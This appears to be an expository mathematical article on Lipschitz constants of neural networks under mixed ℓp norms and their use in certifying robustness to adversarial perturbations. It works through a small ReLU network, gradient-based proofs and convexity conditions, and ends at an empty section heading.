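# Lipschitz constants of neural networks under mixed norms and their role in robustness certification

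## Perturbations, norms and the Lipschitz constant

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of numbers, the colour values of the pixels, and returns a class such as "ship" or "frog". A robustness certificate for such a network is a proof that no change to a particular input below a stated size will alter the predicted class. The stated size is a cautious bound, since a larger change might not alter the class either. One way to obtain a certificate is to use the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the underlying inequality to an 1864 study of Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz.

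The demand for proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network assigns them a different class. Many trained networks are vulnerable to them. The failure of known attacks is weak evidence of robustness because a better attack may succeed, and Brau and colleagues recount that this has happened to one proposed defence after another. A certificate covers every perturbation up to its stated size, including those nobody has tried. It does not establish that the predicted class is correct, so a network that classifies a frog as a ship can be certified to do the same for all nearby images.

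### Class scores and ReLU networks

For an input x, the network computes one score per class, F1(x), F2(x) and so on, and predicts the class with the largest score. The scores are easier to reason about than the predicted class because they change continuously with x, while the class changes abruptly. If the leading score is well ahead and no score can change quickly, the predicted class cannot change near x. So when people speak of the Lipschitz constant of a classifier, they mean that of its score function F, which collects all the scores into one vector.

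Most of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector of biases, and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), to every entry. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. The graph of ReLU has slope 0 for negative t and slope 1 for positive t, so ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

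h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), F1 = h1, F2 = h2.

At the input (2, 1) the scores are 3 and 1, so the network predicts class 1. Lowering x2 from 1 to 0 ties the scores at 2, and lowering it any further makes the network predict class 2. No smaller movement produces a tie, so the largest radius that can be certified for this input is exactly 1. We can find this radius by inspection, but for a network with thousands of inputs and millions of units we have to settle for bounds.

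### Three sizes of a perturbation

"Smaller movement" needs a definition once more than one coordinate moves. Let δ = (δ1, …, δn) be the perturbation, the list of changes to the n input values. A norm is a rule that gives each such list a length: only the zero list has length zero, doubling the list doubles the length, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. Three norms do nearly all the work:

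- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes: ‖δ‖1 = |δ1| + … + |δn|
- ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖2 = √(δ1² + … + δn²)
- ℓ∞, the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = the maximum of |δ1|, …, |δn|

The perturbation (3, −4) has ℓ1 size 7, ℓ2 size 5 and ℓ∞ size 4.

The three differ far more on a real image. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An image file stores each number as one of 256 brightness levels, so adjacent levels are 1/255 apart. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) uses budgets that are common for this collection: 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 1.0 in ℓ1. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker may shift all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 budget can shift a single value by half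 its range, but only about 2.3 levels per value if spread evenly. The ℓ1 budget can shift one value from 0 to 1, but if spread evenly it shifts each value by less than a tenth of a level, which rounding would remove.

None of these budgets contains another, and this has consequences for certificates. Jiang and colleagues trained one network to be certifiable under the ℓ∞ budget and another under the ℓ2 budget, then ran a verifier, a program that searches for robustness proofs, on both. For the ℓ∞-trained network it certified 36.3% of test images under ℓ∞ and 6.0% under ℓ2. For the ℓ2-trained network it certified 56.5% under ℓ2 and none at all under ℓ∞. Part of the reason is plain geometry. A proof for all ℓ∞ perturbations up to 8/255 covers every ℓ2 perturbation up to 8/255 as well, but that is only a sixteenth of the ℓ2 budget. A proof for the whole ℓ2 budget covers ℓ∞ perturbations of 2.3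 levels, not 8. (The percentages count what the verifier could prove, so the true robustness may be higher.)

The general ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes, where p can be any number from 1 upwards. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers usually default to ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ without asking how the choice affects the perturbation. Across several image datasets and network architectures, they found that values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing the image smoothly. A perturbation with a small norm can still be harmful. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) warns that one with small ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms can be concentrated in a handful of pixels and leave the image unrecognisable. Because a norm is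 a simplified model of an attacker, the relevance of a certificate depends on how well its norm represents the attacks of concern.

### Dual norms and operator norms

Suppose a score changes linearly with the input, so that moving the input by δ changes the score by w1δ1 + … + wnδn, the inner product of δ with a fixed weight vector w. How much can an attacker with budget ε raise the score?

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. This gains ε(|w1| + … + |wn|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does best by changing only the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value, which gains ε times the ℓ∞ norm of w. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker does best by moving in the direction of w, which gains ε times the ℓ2 norm of w. For w = (3, −4) and ε = 1, the gains are 7, 4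 and 5 respectively.

The general notion is the dual norm. For a norm α, the dual norm of w is the largest inner product that w has with any list v whose α-length is at most 1:

‖w‖α\* = the maximum of w1v1 + … + wnvn over all v with ‖v‖α ≤ 1.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Therefore, when an attacker's perturbation is bounded in ℓ∞, the relevant size of the weights is their ℓ1 norm.

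A layer of a network produces many numbers, not one, so its output needs a norm too. Let M be a matrix, and Mv the list that results from multiplying M by v. The operator norm of M from α to β is the largest β-length that M gives to any list of α-length at most 1:

‖M‖(α→β) = the maximum of ‖Mv‖β over all v with ‖v‖α ≤ 1.

The operator norm is a mixed norm when α and β differ. If M has a single row w, the output is a single number and the operator norm is the dual norm of w.

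The operator norm is defined as a maximum over infinitely many lists v, but Lewis (2023), in *A top nine list*, proves a formula for each of the nine combinations of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. When the input norm is ℓ1, the output Mv is a weighted sum of the columns of M, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1, so it is never longer than the longest column. The operator norm is therefore the largest column length, measured in β. When the output norm is ℓ∞, the length of the output is its largest entry in absolute value. Each entry is the inner product of v with one row, so the operator norm is the largest row length, measured in the dual of α. When the input norm is ℓ∞, the permitted inputs fill a box. Every point of the box is a weighted average of its corners, and the image of an average is never longer than the longest image of a corner, so it is enough to check the corners, which are the lists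 made up entirely of 1s and −1s. There are 2ⁿ of these for n inputs, which suggests that some norms take much more computation than others. From ℓ2 to ℓ2, the operator norm is the largest singular value of M, the greatest factor by which M stretches straight-line distance. For other exponents, *On the Induced Norms of Matrices and Grothendieck problems* (2026) covers several special classes of matrices and notes that almost no explicit formulas exist for general ones.

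The first layer of the worked network has the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its columns happen to be the same two lists. Here are its nine operator norms, with √2 ≈ 1.41:

| Input norm α | output in ℓ1 | output in ℓ2 | output in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | √2 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | √2 | √2 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom row comes from the corners. W sends (1, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, 2), and it sends the other two corners to the same lists with the signs reversed. Each list has a single non-zero entry of size 2, so its length is 2 in every norm. The top row comes from the columns of W, which both have ℓ1 size 2, ℓ2 size √2 and ℓ∞ size 1. In the middle row, the ℓ2 entry is √2 because W multiplies every straight-line distance by exactly √2, and the ℓ∞ entry is √2 because both rows of W have ℓ2 length √2. The ℓ1 entry is 2, attained at the input (1, 0), which has ℓ2 length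 1 and goes to (1, 1), which has ℓ1 size 2.

The matrix W, with entries 1, 1, 1 and −1, therefore has norm 1, 1.41 or 2, depending on the norms chosen for its input and output. None of these values is more correct than the others, so a statement that a layer has norm 1.41 is incomplete unless it names both norms.

### The Lipschitz constant from α to β

An operator norm compares the length of an output with the length of an input. For a network, which is not a single matrix, one compares differences instead. Take two different inputs x and y from some domain X, and divide the change in the scores by the change in the input:

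L(α→β) = the supremum of ‖F(x) − F(y)‖β / ‖x − y‖α over all x ≠ y in X.

The supremum is the smallest number that none of these ratios exceeds. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) use this definition, with an arbitrary norm on each side, in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*. It follows that if x moves by at most ε in α, the scores move by at most L(α→β) · ε in β. An upper bound on L(α→β) gives a weaker guarantee of the same kind, so it is still useful when the exact value is too hard to compute, whereas a number smaller than L(α→β) gives no such guarantee.

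For a layer without its ReLU, F(x) = Mx + b, the biases b cancel in the difference and L(α→β) is exactly the operator norm of M. In the worked network, each score changes by no more than the corresponding entry of W(x − y), because ReLU never enlarges a difference. The operator norm of W is therefore an upper bound on L(α→β) for each of the nine pairs. The bound is attained where x1 is larger than |x2|, because both hidden units then receive positive numbers, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the network coincides with W. The nine entries of the table are therefore the network's nine Lipschitz constants over the whole input space. This shortcut does not work for deeper networks, where most computations instead use the fact that on a convex domain the constant equals the largest norm of the network's gradient, its list of slopes.

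The Lipschitz constant depends on the domain X as well as the norms. L(α→β) is the global constant when X is the entire input space, and a local constant when X is a limited region, such as all inputs within a certain distance of one image. For example, at inputs within ℓ∞ distance 1 of (−3, 0), both hidden units receive negative numbers and both scores stay at 0, so the local constant is 0 for every pair of norms. Within the same distance of (0, 3), only the first unit is active, and L(1→1) is 1, half its global value, while L(∞→∞) is still 2. A local constant never exceeds the global one, and a certificate for one image needs only the local constant for the region around that image.

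Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, remark that a Lipschitz constant with different norms on the two sides is non-standard in mathematics but useful for certification. It is useful because the threat model determines the input norm, while the analyst chooses the output norm. If the attacker may shift every pixel by up to 8 levels, the input norm α is ℓ∞. An analyst who uses ℓ2 instead because it is easier to compute either certifies against a different threat or must convert the result to ℓ∞, which loosens the bound. The attacker has no budget for class scores, so the analyst should choose the output norm that is most informative about the decision.

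In the worked network, measuring the change in the scores in ℓ1 rather than ℓ∞ gives a guarantee twice as strong, even though both Lipschitz constants equal 2. Suppose the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. L(∞→∞) = 2 means that each score changes by at most 2ε. This bound allows one score to fall by 2ε while the other rises by 2ε, which would close the gap between them by 4ε. L(∞→1) = 2 means that the sizes of the two changes add up to at most 2ε, so the gap can close by no more than 2ε.

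This way of bounding networks dates back to the start of research on adversarial examples in deep image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, bounded the ℓ2 magnification of each layer of the eight-layer image classifier AlexNet separately, with bounds ranging from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. At worst, the magnifications of successive layers multiply, and the ReLUs in between add nothing, so the product of the eight bounds, roughly 790,000, bounds the whole network. Under this bound, a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.5 could move the scores by nearly 400,000, so the bound rules out nothing of interest. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, whereas a small one would prove that they do not.

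## Why the largest gradient norm equals the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant is a supremum over all pairs of inputs in a domain, and there are too many pairs to try. Most methods for deep networks therefore examine one input at a time, through the slopes of the network at that input. These slopes form the Jacobian J(x), the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when only input j moves. A function f with a single output has a Jacobian with a single row, the gradient ∇f(x). The following theorem justifies working with slopes:

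*Let F be a function with a finite Lipschitz constant on an open convex domain X. Then L(α→β) is the supremum of the operator norm ‖J(x)‖(α→β) over all points x of X at which F is differentiable.*

A domain is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and open if every point has a small ball around it that stays inside the domain. For a single output, the operator norm is the dual norm, so the theorem becomes L = sup ‖∇f(x)‖α\*. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this is the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

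### The proof for a smooth function with one output

We first assume that f has one output and is continuously differentiable. We must show that no pair of points gives a ratio above the largest gradient norm, and that some pairs give ratios arbitrarily close to it.

Take two points x and y in X and write v = y − x. As t runs from 0 to 1, the point x + tv travels along the segment from x to y, which stays inside X because X is convex. Let h(t) = f(x + tv) be the values of f along the way. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the inner product of the gradient with v:

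h′(t) = ∇f(x + tv) · v.

The definition of the dual norm, rescaled to a vector of any length, says that this inner product is at most ‖∇f(x + tv)‖α\* · ‖v‖α. The total change in f is the integral of its slope, so

|f(y) − f(x)| = |∫₀¹ h′(t) dt| ≤ (sup ‖∇f‖α\*) · ‖y − x‖α.

Dividing by ‖y − x‖α shows that L is at most the supremum of the gradient norms.

For the converse, pick any point z in X and a direction v of α-length 1 that maximizes ∇f(z) · v, so that ∇f(z) · v = ‖∇f(z)‖α\*. Such a direction exists because the unit ball of a norm is closed and bounded. Since X is open, z + tv is also in X for small t > 0. The Lipschitz ratio for z and z + tv is |f(z + tv) − f(z)| / t, which approaches ‖∇f(z)‖α\* as t shrinks to 0. No Lipschitz ratio exceeds L, so the limit doesn't either. Since z was arbitrary, L is at least the supremum of the gradient norms, and the two numbers are equal.

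Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, prove the theorem for one differentiable output in essentially this way. Their version covers networks with smooth activations but not ReLU networks. One smooth activation is softplus, s(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ), whose slope eᵗ/(1 + eᵗ) rises gradually from 0 to 1.

A softplus function makes the two halves of the proof visible. Replace the ReLU in the first score of the worked network by softplus, which gives f(x1, x2) = s(x1 + x2), and consider all inputs within ℓ∞ distance 1 of the origin. The gradient has two equal entries, each the slope of s at x1 + x2, so its ℓ1 norm is twice that slope. On this domain x1 + x2 stays below 2, where the slope of s is about 0.881, and the Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ inputs is therefore about 1.76. The two opposite corners (−1, −1) and (1,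 1) give a ratio of only 1, because the segment between them passes through flat and steep parts of f and the ratio averages over them. Moving the first point up to (0.9, 0.9) raises the ratio to 1.74, and with (0.99, 0.99) it is 1.76 to two decimals. (The corners lie on the edge of the open domain, but points just inside give nearly the same ratios.)

The proof also shows that the gradient norm at any single point is a lower bound on L, so sampling gradients can only bound L from below. An upper bound on L requires a bound on the gradient norm over the entire domain.

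### What directional derivatives do

It may seem odd that these two quantities agree. A Lipschitz ratio compares two points, and two points determine a single direction, the one that leads from the first to the second. A gradient norm belongs to a single point and is a maximum over all directions. The directional derivative connects them, because it depends on one point and one direction:

f′(x; v) = the limit of (f(x + tv) − f(x)) / t as t shrinks to 0 from above.

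As a second point approaches x along a direction v of α-length 1, the Lipschitz ratio between the two points tends to the absolute value of the directional derivative, |f′(x; v)|. If f is differentiable at x, then f′(x; v) = ∇f(x) · v, so its largest value over all directions of α-length 1 is the dual norm of the gradient. The supremum over pairs of points thus becomes a supremum over points and, at each point, a supremum over directions. The dual norm gives a formula for the supremum over directions.

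The first score of the worked network, F1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), has gradient (1, 1) at the input (2, 1). Under the ℓ∞ norm, the directions (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) all have length 1, and their directional derivatives are 0, 1 and 2. Comparing two points separated along (1, −1) would therefore show no change in F1. Only the direction (1, 1) gives the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, 2. Under the ℓ1 norm, (1, 1) has length 2, so F1 increases at a rate of 1 per unit length in that direction, and no other direction gives a higher rate. The gradient is the same in both cases, but the largest rate differs because the input norm determines which steps have length 1.

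Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) follow this chain explicitly in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*. They first show that the directional derivative along v has β-length at most L(α→β) · ‖v‖α, because it is a limit of Lipschitz ratios. They then maximise over v to bound the Jacobian's operator norm by L(α→β).

Directional derivatives are also useful for ReLU networks because a ReLU network has a one-sided directional derivative at every input and in every direction, even at kinks. For example, ReLU(t) has no derivative at t = 0, but it has a rate of change in each direction, 1 to the right and 0 to the left. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use this fact to extend a robustness guarantee from smooth classifiers to ReLU networks, replacing the largest gradient norm with the largest one-sided directional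 derivative. Returning from directional derivatives to Jacobians, which are what software computes, takes more work.

### From one output to many

The mean value theorem fails for functions with several outputs. It states that a smooth function with one input and one output has, somewhere between any two points, a slope equal to its average rate of change between them. For example, F(t) = (cos t, sin t) goes once around a circle as t runs from 0 to 2π. It ends where it started, so its average rate of change is (0, 0), but its derivative is never zero.

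A dual vector avoids the difficulty by collapsing the outputs into one number. For any output vector u, the length ‖u‖β equals the largest inner product c · u over all c whose dual norm ‖c‖β\* is at most 1. (This is the definition of the dual norm applied twice, since the dual of the dual is the original norm.) Fix x and y, and choose the c for which c · (F(y) − F(x)) = ‖F(y) − F(x)‖β. The function c · F has a single output, and its slope along the segment is c · J(x + tv)v. This slope satisfies

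|c · J(x + tv)v| ≤ ‖J(x + tv)v‖β ≤ ‖J(x + tv)‖(α→β) · ‖v‖α,

and integrating it gives the upper bound as before. The University of Pennsylvania's *Mean Value Theorems* apply the same device, a fixed vector multiplied into the outputs, to carry the one-output theorem over to functions with many outputs. The converse needs no dual vector: one steps from z in the direction v for which ‖J(z)v‖β is largest.

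In the worked network with β = ℓ1, the dual norm is ℓ∞, and the extreme choices of c are the vectors whose entries are each 1 or −1. These choices give F1 + F2, F1 − F2, and their negatives. Where x1 > |x2|, F1 + F2 = 2·x1 and F1 − F2 = 2·x2. Their gradients, (2, 0) and (0, 2), both have ℓ1 norm 2, which matches the value L(∞→1) = 2 found from the corners of the box.

### Kinks and the generalized Jacobian

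A function F is differentiable at x if a single matrix J(x) makes F(x + u) equal to F(x) + J(x)u for every small u, up to an error that shrinks faster than u. A ReLU network is not differentiable where a hidden unit switches on or off. At the origin of the worked network, F1 rises at rate 1 along (1, 0) but stays at 0 along (−1, 0), whereas a matrix that gives rate 1 in the first direction must give rate −1 in the second.

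Such points are rare. Rademacher's theorem states that a Lipschitz function on an open subset of n-dimensional space is differentiable at almost every point, which means that the exceptional points have n-dimensional volume zero. In the plane, for example, a line has zero area. Heinonen, in *Lectures on Lipschitz Analysis*, proves the theorem through directional derivatives, treating one output at a time:

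1. Fix a direction v. On each line parallel to v, the function f is a Lipschitz function of one variable, and a theorem of Lebesgue gives it a slope at almost every point of the line. Fubini's theorem, which computes a volume by adding up the lengths of its slices, then shows that the directional derivative along v exists at almost every point of the space. Applied to the coordinate directions, this yields the partial derivatives and so a candidate for the gradient.
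2. For each fixed v, the directional derivative equals v · ∇f(x) at almost every x. Heinonen multiplies the difference quotient by a smooth function that vanishes outside a bounded region, integrates, and shifts the quotient onto the smooth function, where ordinary calculus applies.
3. The exceptional points may differ from one direction to another, and there are uncountably many directions. So Heinonen picks a countable list of directions that comes arbitrarily close to every other. Countably many sets of volume zero still have volume zero together. Outside them, the Lipschitz condition takes care of all remaining directions, because the difference quotients for two nearby directions differ by at most a constant times the distance between the directions.

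At the exceptional points, we replace the Jacobian with the generalized Jacobian, which Clarke (1976) defines in *On the Inverse Function Theorem*. The generalized Jacobian of F at x is the convex hull of all limits of Jacobians along sequences of differentiable points that converge to x. The hull contains these limits and all their weighted averages. For ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the hull is the interval from 0 to 1. For the worked network at the origin, the generalized Jacobian consists of all matrices with rows a·(1, 1) and b·(1, −1), where a and b each range from 0 to 1. Clarke used this definition to prove that a function with kinks has a local inverse near x if every matrix in its generalized Jacobian at x is invertible.

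Adding these extra matrices does not change the supremum in the theorem. A norm is continuous, so the norm of a limit cannot exceed the supremum of the norms along the sequence. By the triangle inequality, the norm of a weighted average is at most the largest norm among the matrices being averaged. We can therefore take the supremum over differentiable points only or over the generalized Jacobian at all points.

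For ReLU networks there is even more freedom. Nazarov and colleagues prove that the supremum stays the same if one takes any single member of the generalized Jacobian at almost every point and ignores the rest. Their proof covers all functions that are *definable*, a technical condition that rules out infinitely many oscillations and that nearly all practical networks satisfy. It fails for Lipschitz functions in general. There are functions of one variable with Lipschitz constant 1 whose generalized Jacobian is the full interval from −1 to 1 at every point, and someone who always picked 0 from that interval would arrive at a constant of 0. (Standard software can return a value outside the generalized Jacobian at a kink, so the freedom does not extend to whatever number a program happens to output there.)

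### Segments that lie inside a kink

Rademacher's theorem alone does not complete the proof. The argument for the smooth case integrates the slope of F along the segment from x to y, but in two or more dimensions a segment has volume zero, so F may be non-differentiable at every point on it.

This happens in the worked network, where the second hidden unit, ReLU(x1 − x2), has a kink along the whole line x1 = x2. The Jacobian does not exist anywhere on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the expression J(x + tv)v in the integral is undefined there. Yet the scores at (t, t) are 2t and 0, so the directional derivative of F along the segment is (2, 0) throughout.

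Jordan and Dimakis, whose theorem covers arbitrary norms, several outputs and kinks, handle this case with their Lemma 3. It states that for a fixed direction v, no directional derivative has norm greater than the supremum of ‖J(z)v‖β over the differentiable points z. This lets one integrate directional derivatives along the segment and bound them by Jacobians elsewhere in the domain. The lemma is true, but the printed proof has a gap.

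The proof takes a point x with a nearly maximal directional derivative and a step t small enough that the difference quotient (F(x + tv) − F(x)) / t is close to that derivative. With t fixed, it replaces x with a point x′ where F is differentiable, close enough to x that the quotient barely changes. How close x′ must be depends on t. Letting the step shrink to 0 at x′ is then supposed to show that the directional derivative there is almost as large as the one at x. But x′ was chosen to keep the quotient nearly unchanged only for the original t, and a smaller step may require a different x′.

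A small ReLU network shows that the last move can fail. Let

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − |x2|) − ReLU(−x1 − |x2|),

where |x2| = ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2). On the horizontal axis g equals x1, so at the origin its directional derivative along v = (1, 0) is 1. In the wedges above and below the origin, where |x1| < |x2|, g is constantly 0. Take the step t = 0.1 and the differentiable point x′ = (0, 0.001). Then g rises from 0 at x′ to 0.099 at (0.1, 0.001), and the quotient is 0.99, very close to 1. The directional derivative at x′, however, is 0, because x′ lies inside a flat wedge.

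In the same example, g increases by 0.099 from (0, 0.001) to (0.1, 0.001), so its slope along that segment must be at least 0.99 somewhere. The slope is in fact 1 wherever x1 is above 0.001 on the segment. We should therefore look for the steep Jacobian along the whole shifted segment rather than only at its starting point.

Fubini's theorem turns this into a proof. Let N be the set of points at which F is not differentiable, and let v = y − x. Shift the segment from x to y sideways by a small vector u perpendicular to v. The volume of N is the accumulated length of its intersections with all lines parallel to v, and since the volume is zero, the length is zero on almost every such line. For almost every u, therefore, F is differentiable at almost every point of the shifted segment. Along that segment F is a Lipschitz function of the single variable t. The fundamental theorem of calculus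 holds for Lipschitz functions of one variable, as Heinonen notes, so the integral of J(x + u + tv)v over t from 0 to 1 gives the full change in F, and

‖F(y + u) − F(x + u)‖β ≤ sup ‖J(z)v‖β,

where z ranges over the differentiable points of X. The right-hand side does not depend on u. Letting u shrink to 0 through the permitted shifts, and using the continuity of F, we get the same bound for ‖F(y) − F(x)‖β. Since ‖J(z)v‖β ≤ ‖J(z)‖(α→β) · ‖y − x‖α, this proves the upper bound in the theorem directly, without Lemma 3. The lemma follows as well: apply the bound to x and x + tv, divide by t, and only then let t shrink, with x held fixed. The converse half of the theorem takes place at a differentiable point and needs no repair.

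In 1976, Clarke used the same technique of nearly coincident parallel segments to prove the opposite kind of bound, that a function cannot shrink distances too much.

Nazarov and colleagues handle the kinks differently, without Lebesgue integrals, if F is definable. They replace the straight segment with a path of two straight pieces that meets the set of kinks at only finitely many points. The extra length can be made as small as one likes. In the worked network, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can go through (0.51, 0.49). This path touches the line x1 = x2 only at its ends, and its Euclidean length exceeds that of the segment by 0.02%. The argument for smooth functions then applies to each piece.

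For ReLU networks, the result can also be proved without either device. Such a network has finitely many linear pieces, so any segment splits into finitely many parts, each of which lies in one closed piece. On each part, F changes by the matrix of that piece times the displacement. If a part runs along the border between two pieces, the matrices on both sides give the same change, because F is continuous. For example, on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) both send (1, 1) to (2, 0). The gap in Lemma 3 is therefore no reason to doubt any constant computed for a ReLU network.

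Jordan and Dimakis make a smaller error in the same proof by assuming that the generalized Jacobian at a differentiable point contains only the ordinary Jacobian. The function x² sin(1/x), with value 0 at x = 0, is a counterexample. Its derivative at 0 is 0, but its slope oscillates between roughly −1 and 1 near 0, so its generalized Jacobian there is the whole interval from −1 to 1. The assumption is correct wherever the derivative is continuous, and it always holds for ReLU networks. The theorem is still true in general, because including limits of Jacobians cannot raise the supremum of the Jacobian norms.

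### Why the domain must be convex

A more serious omission is the convexity assumption in Jordan and Dimakis's Theorem 1. They state the theorem for any "open set", whereas Latorre and colleagues require the set to be open and convex. Nazarov and colleagues point out in a footnote that Jordan and Dimakis's proof uses convexity without stating it as an assumption, since it evaluates F along the segment between two arbitrary points of the domain. None of the four referees who reviewed their paper for NeurIPS 2020 raised this point or questioned Lemma 3.

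The premise is indispensable, as a one-input ReLU network shows. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2)

on the domain made up of the two open intervals (0, 1) and (2, 3). The function is 0 on the left interval and 1 on the right one. It climbs between 1 and 2, which is outside the domain. Its gradient is 0 at every point of the domain, so the largest gradient norm is 0. But the points 0.9 and 2.1 give the ratio 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83, and as the two points approach 1 and 2 the ratio approaches 1. The Lipschitz constant on this domain is 1, and Theorem 1 as printed would make it 0. The lecture notes *Differentiation from ℝm to ℝn* use a similar pair of intervals to show that a function with zero derivative need not be constant.

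The lecture notes fix this by requiring that any two points be joined by a continuous path inside the domain. That is enough to make a function with zero derivative constant, but not enough for the theorem about Lipschitz constants to hold. Heinonen gives the example of a slit plane, which is the plane without the origin and the negative half of the horizontal axis. The map that keeps each point's distance from the origin and halves its angle never stretches small distances, so its Jacobian has ℓ2 norm 1 everywhere. The points (−1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01) lie on opposite sides of the slit, 0.02 apart. The map sends them close to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are 2 apart, so the ratio is about 100. Pairs of points closer to the slit make this ratio arbitrarily large, so the map has no finite Lipschitz constant on this domain.

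If every two points in the domain can be joined by a path inside it of length at most C times the straight-line distance between them, then by a lemma of Heinonen's the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at most C times the largest Jacobian norm. For convex domains, C = 1. In the slit plane no finite C exists, because two points facing each other across the slit can be arbitrarily close while every path between them has to go around the origin.

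The largest Jacobian norm never exceeds the Lipschitz constant on an open domain, convex or not, because the converse half of the proof uses only a small neighbourhood of one point. But if the domain is not convex, the norm may be smaller than the constant, which is dangerous because it then fails as an upper bound.

Openness ensures that every point in the domain has room for a step in the steepest direction. On the horizontal axis alone, the function f(x1, x2) = x2 is constantly 0 and has Lipschitz constant 0, but its gradient (0, 1) has norm 1, because f changes only in directions that leave the axis. On a convex domain that is not open, the largest gradient norm is still an upper bound, so Weng and colleagues state their version for closed convex sets as an inequality. The distinction doesn't matter for a closed ball, because every point on its surface is a limit of interior points, and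 a continuous function therefore has the same Lipschitz constant on the ball as on its interior.

Ordinary robustness certificates meet the convexity requirement because they use either the whole input space, which is convex, or a ball around one input. A ball of radius ε around x0 is convex in any norm, because if two perturbations u and w have length at most ε, then by the triangle inequality so does every weighted average (1 − t)u + tw. Restricting the ball to valid images, with all pixel values between 0 and 1, preserves convexity, since the valid images form a box and the intersection of two convex sets is convex. A certificate for x0 needs only a domain that contains the segment from x0 to each of its points, because it compares x0 with other points and never two arbitrary points with each other. Omitting the convexity requirement would matter if someone computed the largest gradient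 norm over a union of separate balls, such as those around all images in a test set, and used it to bound how much the scores can differ between one ball and another.

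## Gradients of ReLU networks: linear pieces, kinks and activation patterns

A ReLU network has only finitely many different Jacobians, so the supremum of the Jacobian norm over all inputs where the network is differentiable is a maximum over a finite list. Each unit in the first hidden layer receives an affine function of the input x, which is zero on a hyperplane, positive on one side and negative on the other. The hyperplanes of all first-layer units divide the input space into cells. Inside a cell, no first-layer unit switches between active and inactive, so the layer's outputs are affine in x, and so are the inputs to the second-layer units. The second-layer units therefore divide each cell further along flat boundaries, and the same happens in every later layer.

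The activation pattern at x specifies which units are on and which are off. The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns. Each region is convex because it is defined by one linear inequality per unit.

### The Jacobian of a region

Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or by 0. The chain rule then gives the Jacobian as a product, which Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, write as

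J(x) = W(L) Λ(L−1) W(L−1) … Λ(1) W(1).

Here W(l) is the weight matrix of layer l, and Λ(l) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in that layer and a 0 for each inactive one. The biases do not appear in the product, but they help determine which activation patterns occur and at which inputs.

In the worked network, the sign of F1 − F2 decides the class. Let a and b be the diagonal entries of Λ for the two hidden units. The gradient of F1 − F2 is then a·(1, 1) − b·(1, −1) = (a − b, a + b), which gives four cases:

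| Region | Units on | Gradient of F1 − F2 | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > \|x2\| | both | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 > \|x1\| | first | (1, 1) | 2 | √2 | 1 |
| x2 < −\|x1\| | second | (−1, 1) | 2 | √2 | 1 |
| x1 < −\|x2\| | neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum of each column is 2, so the global Lipschitz constant of F1 − F2 is 2 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations. By duality, the ℓ1 column applies to ℓ∞ perturbations and the ℓ∞ column to ℓ1 perturbations. In a ball entirely within the second region, the local constants for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations are 2, √2 and 1, respectively.

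*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) states the result for any pair of ℓp norms and any continuous piecewise linear function, including networks that sort their activations or take maxima over them. Like Jordan and Dimakis's theorem, this one omits the needed assumption that the domain is convex. The algorithm built on it is unaffected because its input domain is a convex polyhedron.

### Which regions count, and how many there are

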